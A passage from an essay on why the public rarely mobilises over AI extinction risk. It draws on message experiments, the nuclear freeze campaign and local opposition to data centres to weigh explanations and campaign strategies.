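More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, in line with van Zomeren and colleagues' findings. People were also more willing to act over harms that were already happening and harms to others they felt responsible for.

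This is the best evidence so far that extinction is a poor message for recruiting the general public, and it is consistent with the American test. But the forum post doesn't explain how the researchers built the scale, so a score of 14 can't be taken to mean that extinction moved 14 per cent of readers, or a seventh as many as the environment did. The post also doesn't break the petition signatures down by message, so people who read about extinction could have been much less willing to act in general but almost as likely to sign. Jobs ranked differently in the two tests, coming first in America and well behind the environment in Britain, though Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't tested an environmental message.

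Counting signatures and asking people whether they would sign can give different results, so the choice of measure matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two British experiments with 14,779 people, some of whom talked to an AI system that tried to persuade them to support a real petition. In the first, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. But the effects on people's attitudes didn't predict the effects on their actions. A campaign that chooses its message by asking people which they find most convincing could therefore easily miss the one that would get the most people to act.

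Those petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, and none of the messages warned about AI. Still, people were willing to sign a petition about a danger that could kill millions after somebody talked to them about it and showed them the petition. But they were being paid to take a survey, and the researchers doubted that people would engage as readily outside one.

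Climate researchers have run the largest experiment of this kind. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), they tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and gave them real opportunities to act. The most consistently effective message said that collective action works and that taking part feels good. In the terms of the rule, it raised d and b but not the perceived danger. Nobody has published a comparable test on AI.

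Environmental concerns may be an effective way to get people interested in AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental impact on 2,142 Americans, and the negative ones increased support for regulation. But people who want AI regulated because it uses too much electricity would be satisfied by more efficient computers, even if the AI systems running on them were dangerous.

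### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the clearest case of people mobilising over a danger to civilisation. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Anyone could understand the proposal without technical knowledge of weapons.

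Activists for a nuclear freeze began with local votes. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts backed a freeze, and in March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings did too. That June, a million people rallied in New York. In the autumn, freeze proposals were on the ballot in ten states, covering about a third of the American electorate, and won in nine. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate never did, and the resolution would not have bound the president.

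The nuclear freeze campaign weakens several of the explanations for inaction on AI. Its supporters talked openly about burning cities and the end of civilisation and still mobilised people, so neither psychic numbing nor the fear of death makes mobilisation impossible. The campaign also faced a free-rider problem as severe as the one for AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue in a footnote that this exception arose because nuclear war wasn't abstract in the early 1980s, when people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This familiarity probably helped, but the memories were fresher in the mid-1970s, when the movement was much quieter. They also count *The Day After* as successful mobilisation, but Fiske found no flood of letters after the broadcast, and the rally, the state votes and the House resolution all came before it.

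The timing fits a political explanation better. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the movement grew when the government adopted more threatening policies and shut out moderate critics. President Reagan was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and some officials talked as if the country could survive a nuclear war. Arms-control experts who had lost their influence in Washington took their case to the public, giving activists respectable allies.

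The campaign also made it easy to take part. Someone at a Vermont town meeting was already in the room and only had to raise her hand. She could see which of her neighbours agreed with her, which must have corrected any belief that nobody else was worried. The vote by itself did almost nothing to prevent a war, so d was still tiny, but voting took almost no effort and gave her some satisfaction.

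People may have believed in nuclear war more than they now believe in extinction from AI. People in Fiske's Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war at one in three, while Coleman and colleagues' median American put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent. Nuclear weapons also existed and had killed people, but AI's worst dangers are still a forecast. So the nuclear freeze movement isn't evidence against doubt as an explanation for the public's apparent apathy about AI.

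The movement against nuclear weapons didn't need most Americans to be active. A million marchers was fewer than one American in 200, and Fiske found that most people did nothing about nuclear war even in those years. The public could have seemed apathetic even during one of the largest protest movements in American history.

### Data centres

Data centres have mobilised far more Americans than the risk of extinction has. The number of local groups opposing them more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post says opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one small town in Pennsylvania, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures stopped a project. The author wants to build a political movement and takes these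 figures from other sources, so they may be overestimates.

The elections of November 2026 gave clearer evidence that opposition to data centers is broad. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data center built in their community. Several winning candidates, such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had made the issue central to their campaigns.

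Almost all the conditions that predict protest were present. Residents objected to a particular decision by an identifiable company. They expected problems with noise, water and electricity bills, while the profits went to investors elsewhere. They already knew one another and could complain to a council with the power to refuse permission.

Even a selfish person has reason to join in. Julia might expect the data centre planned for the end of her street to take $9,000 off the value of her house. If 1,800 signatures would stop it and each accounts for an equal share of the result, signing is worth $5 to her and takes a minute. Paula's letter about AI safety took an hour and was worth a tenth of a cent to her, so Julia could be more active than Paula without caring more.

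The campaign therefore supports the explanations based on efficacy and collective action. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans have given up on influencing the AI industry, because many of them have beaten it locally. But the harm was nearby, imminent, visible and stoppable, so the campaign can't show which of these conditions mattered most. It also doesn't test numbing, because neighbours were protecting themselves rather than billions of strangers.

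| Condition | Nuclear freeze | Data centres | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already visible | Only in the past, in Japan | Yes, or expected soon | No |
| Someone to be angry with | Two governments | A company and its investors | AI companies |
| Existing groups to join through | Churches, doctors' groups, town meetings | Neighbourhoods | Few |
| Simple act that takes little time | Voting at a meeting or election | Signing a local petition | Emailing a lawmaker |
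| Local body that can stop it | No | Yes | No |

The freeze campaign grew without a harm people could see around them or a council that could prevent it, so a large movement doesn't need either. Both campaigns had groups that people already belonged to, whereas most people worried about extinction from AI would have to join a group of strangers. Two cases can't prove that this difference is decisive, but campaigners could change it, for instance by working through churches and unions.

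### Whether one movement can help another

Some campaigners hope that people who fight a data centre will go on to demand safer AI. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also more opposed to local data centres, so some of the opposition may come from people who were already uneasy about AI and found a way to act on it. Alternatively, people may have turned against AI because they disliked having a data centre near their homes.

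The movement against data centres has so far kept supporters in both parties. In 2026, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed local data centres. AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue when Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, and parties had not taken firm positions on it. Keeping support in both parties may be harder for a campaign about extinction after President Trump called the danger a hoax.

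ControlAI is wary of relying on other causes and says on its American website that it doesn't support policies that fail to deal with extinction risk. A campaign can achieve another cause's goal without reducing that risk. Julia's neighbours, for example, could accept a data centre that paid for its own power and water, or persuade the company to build in the next county. Either would settle their complaint, but the company could still train the same AI system.
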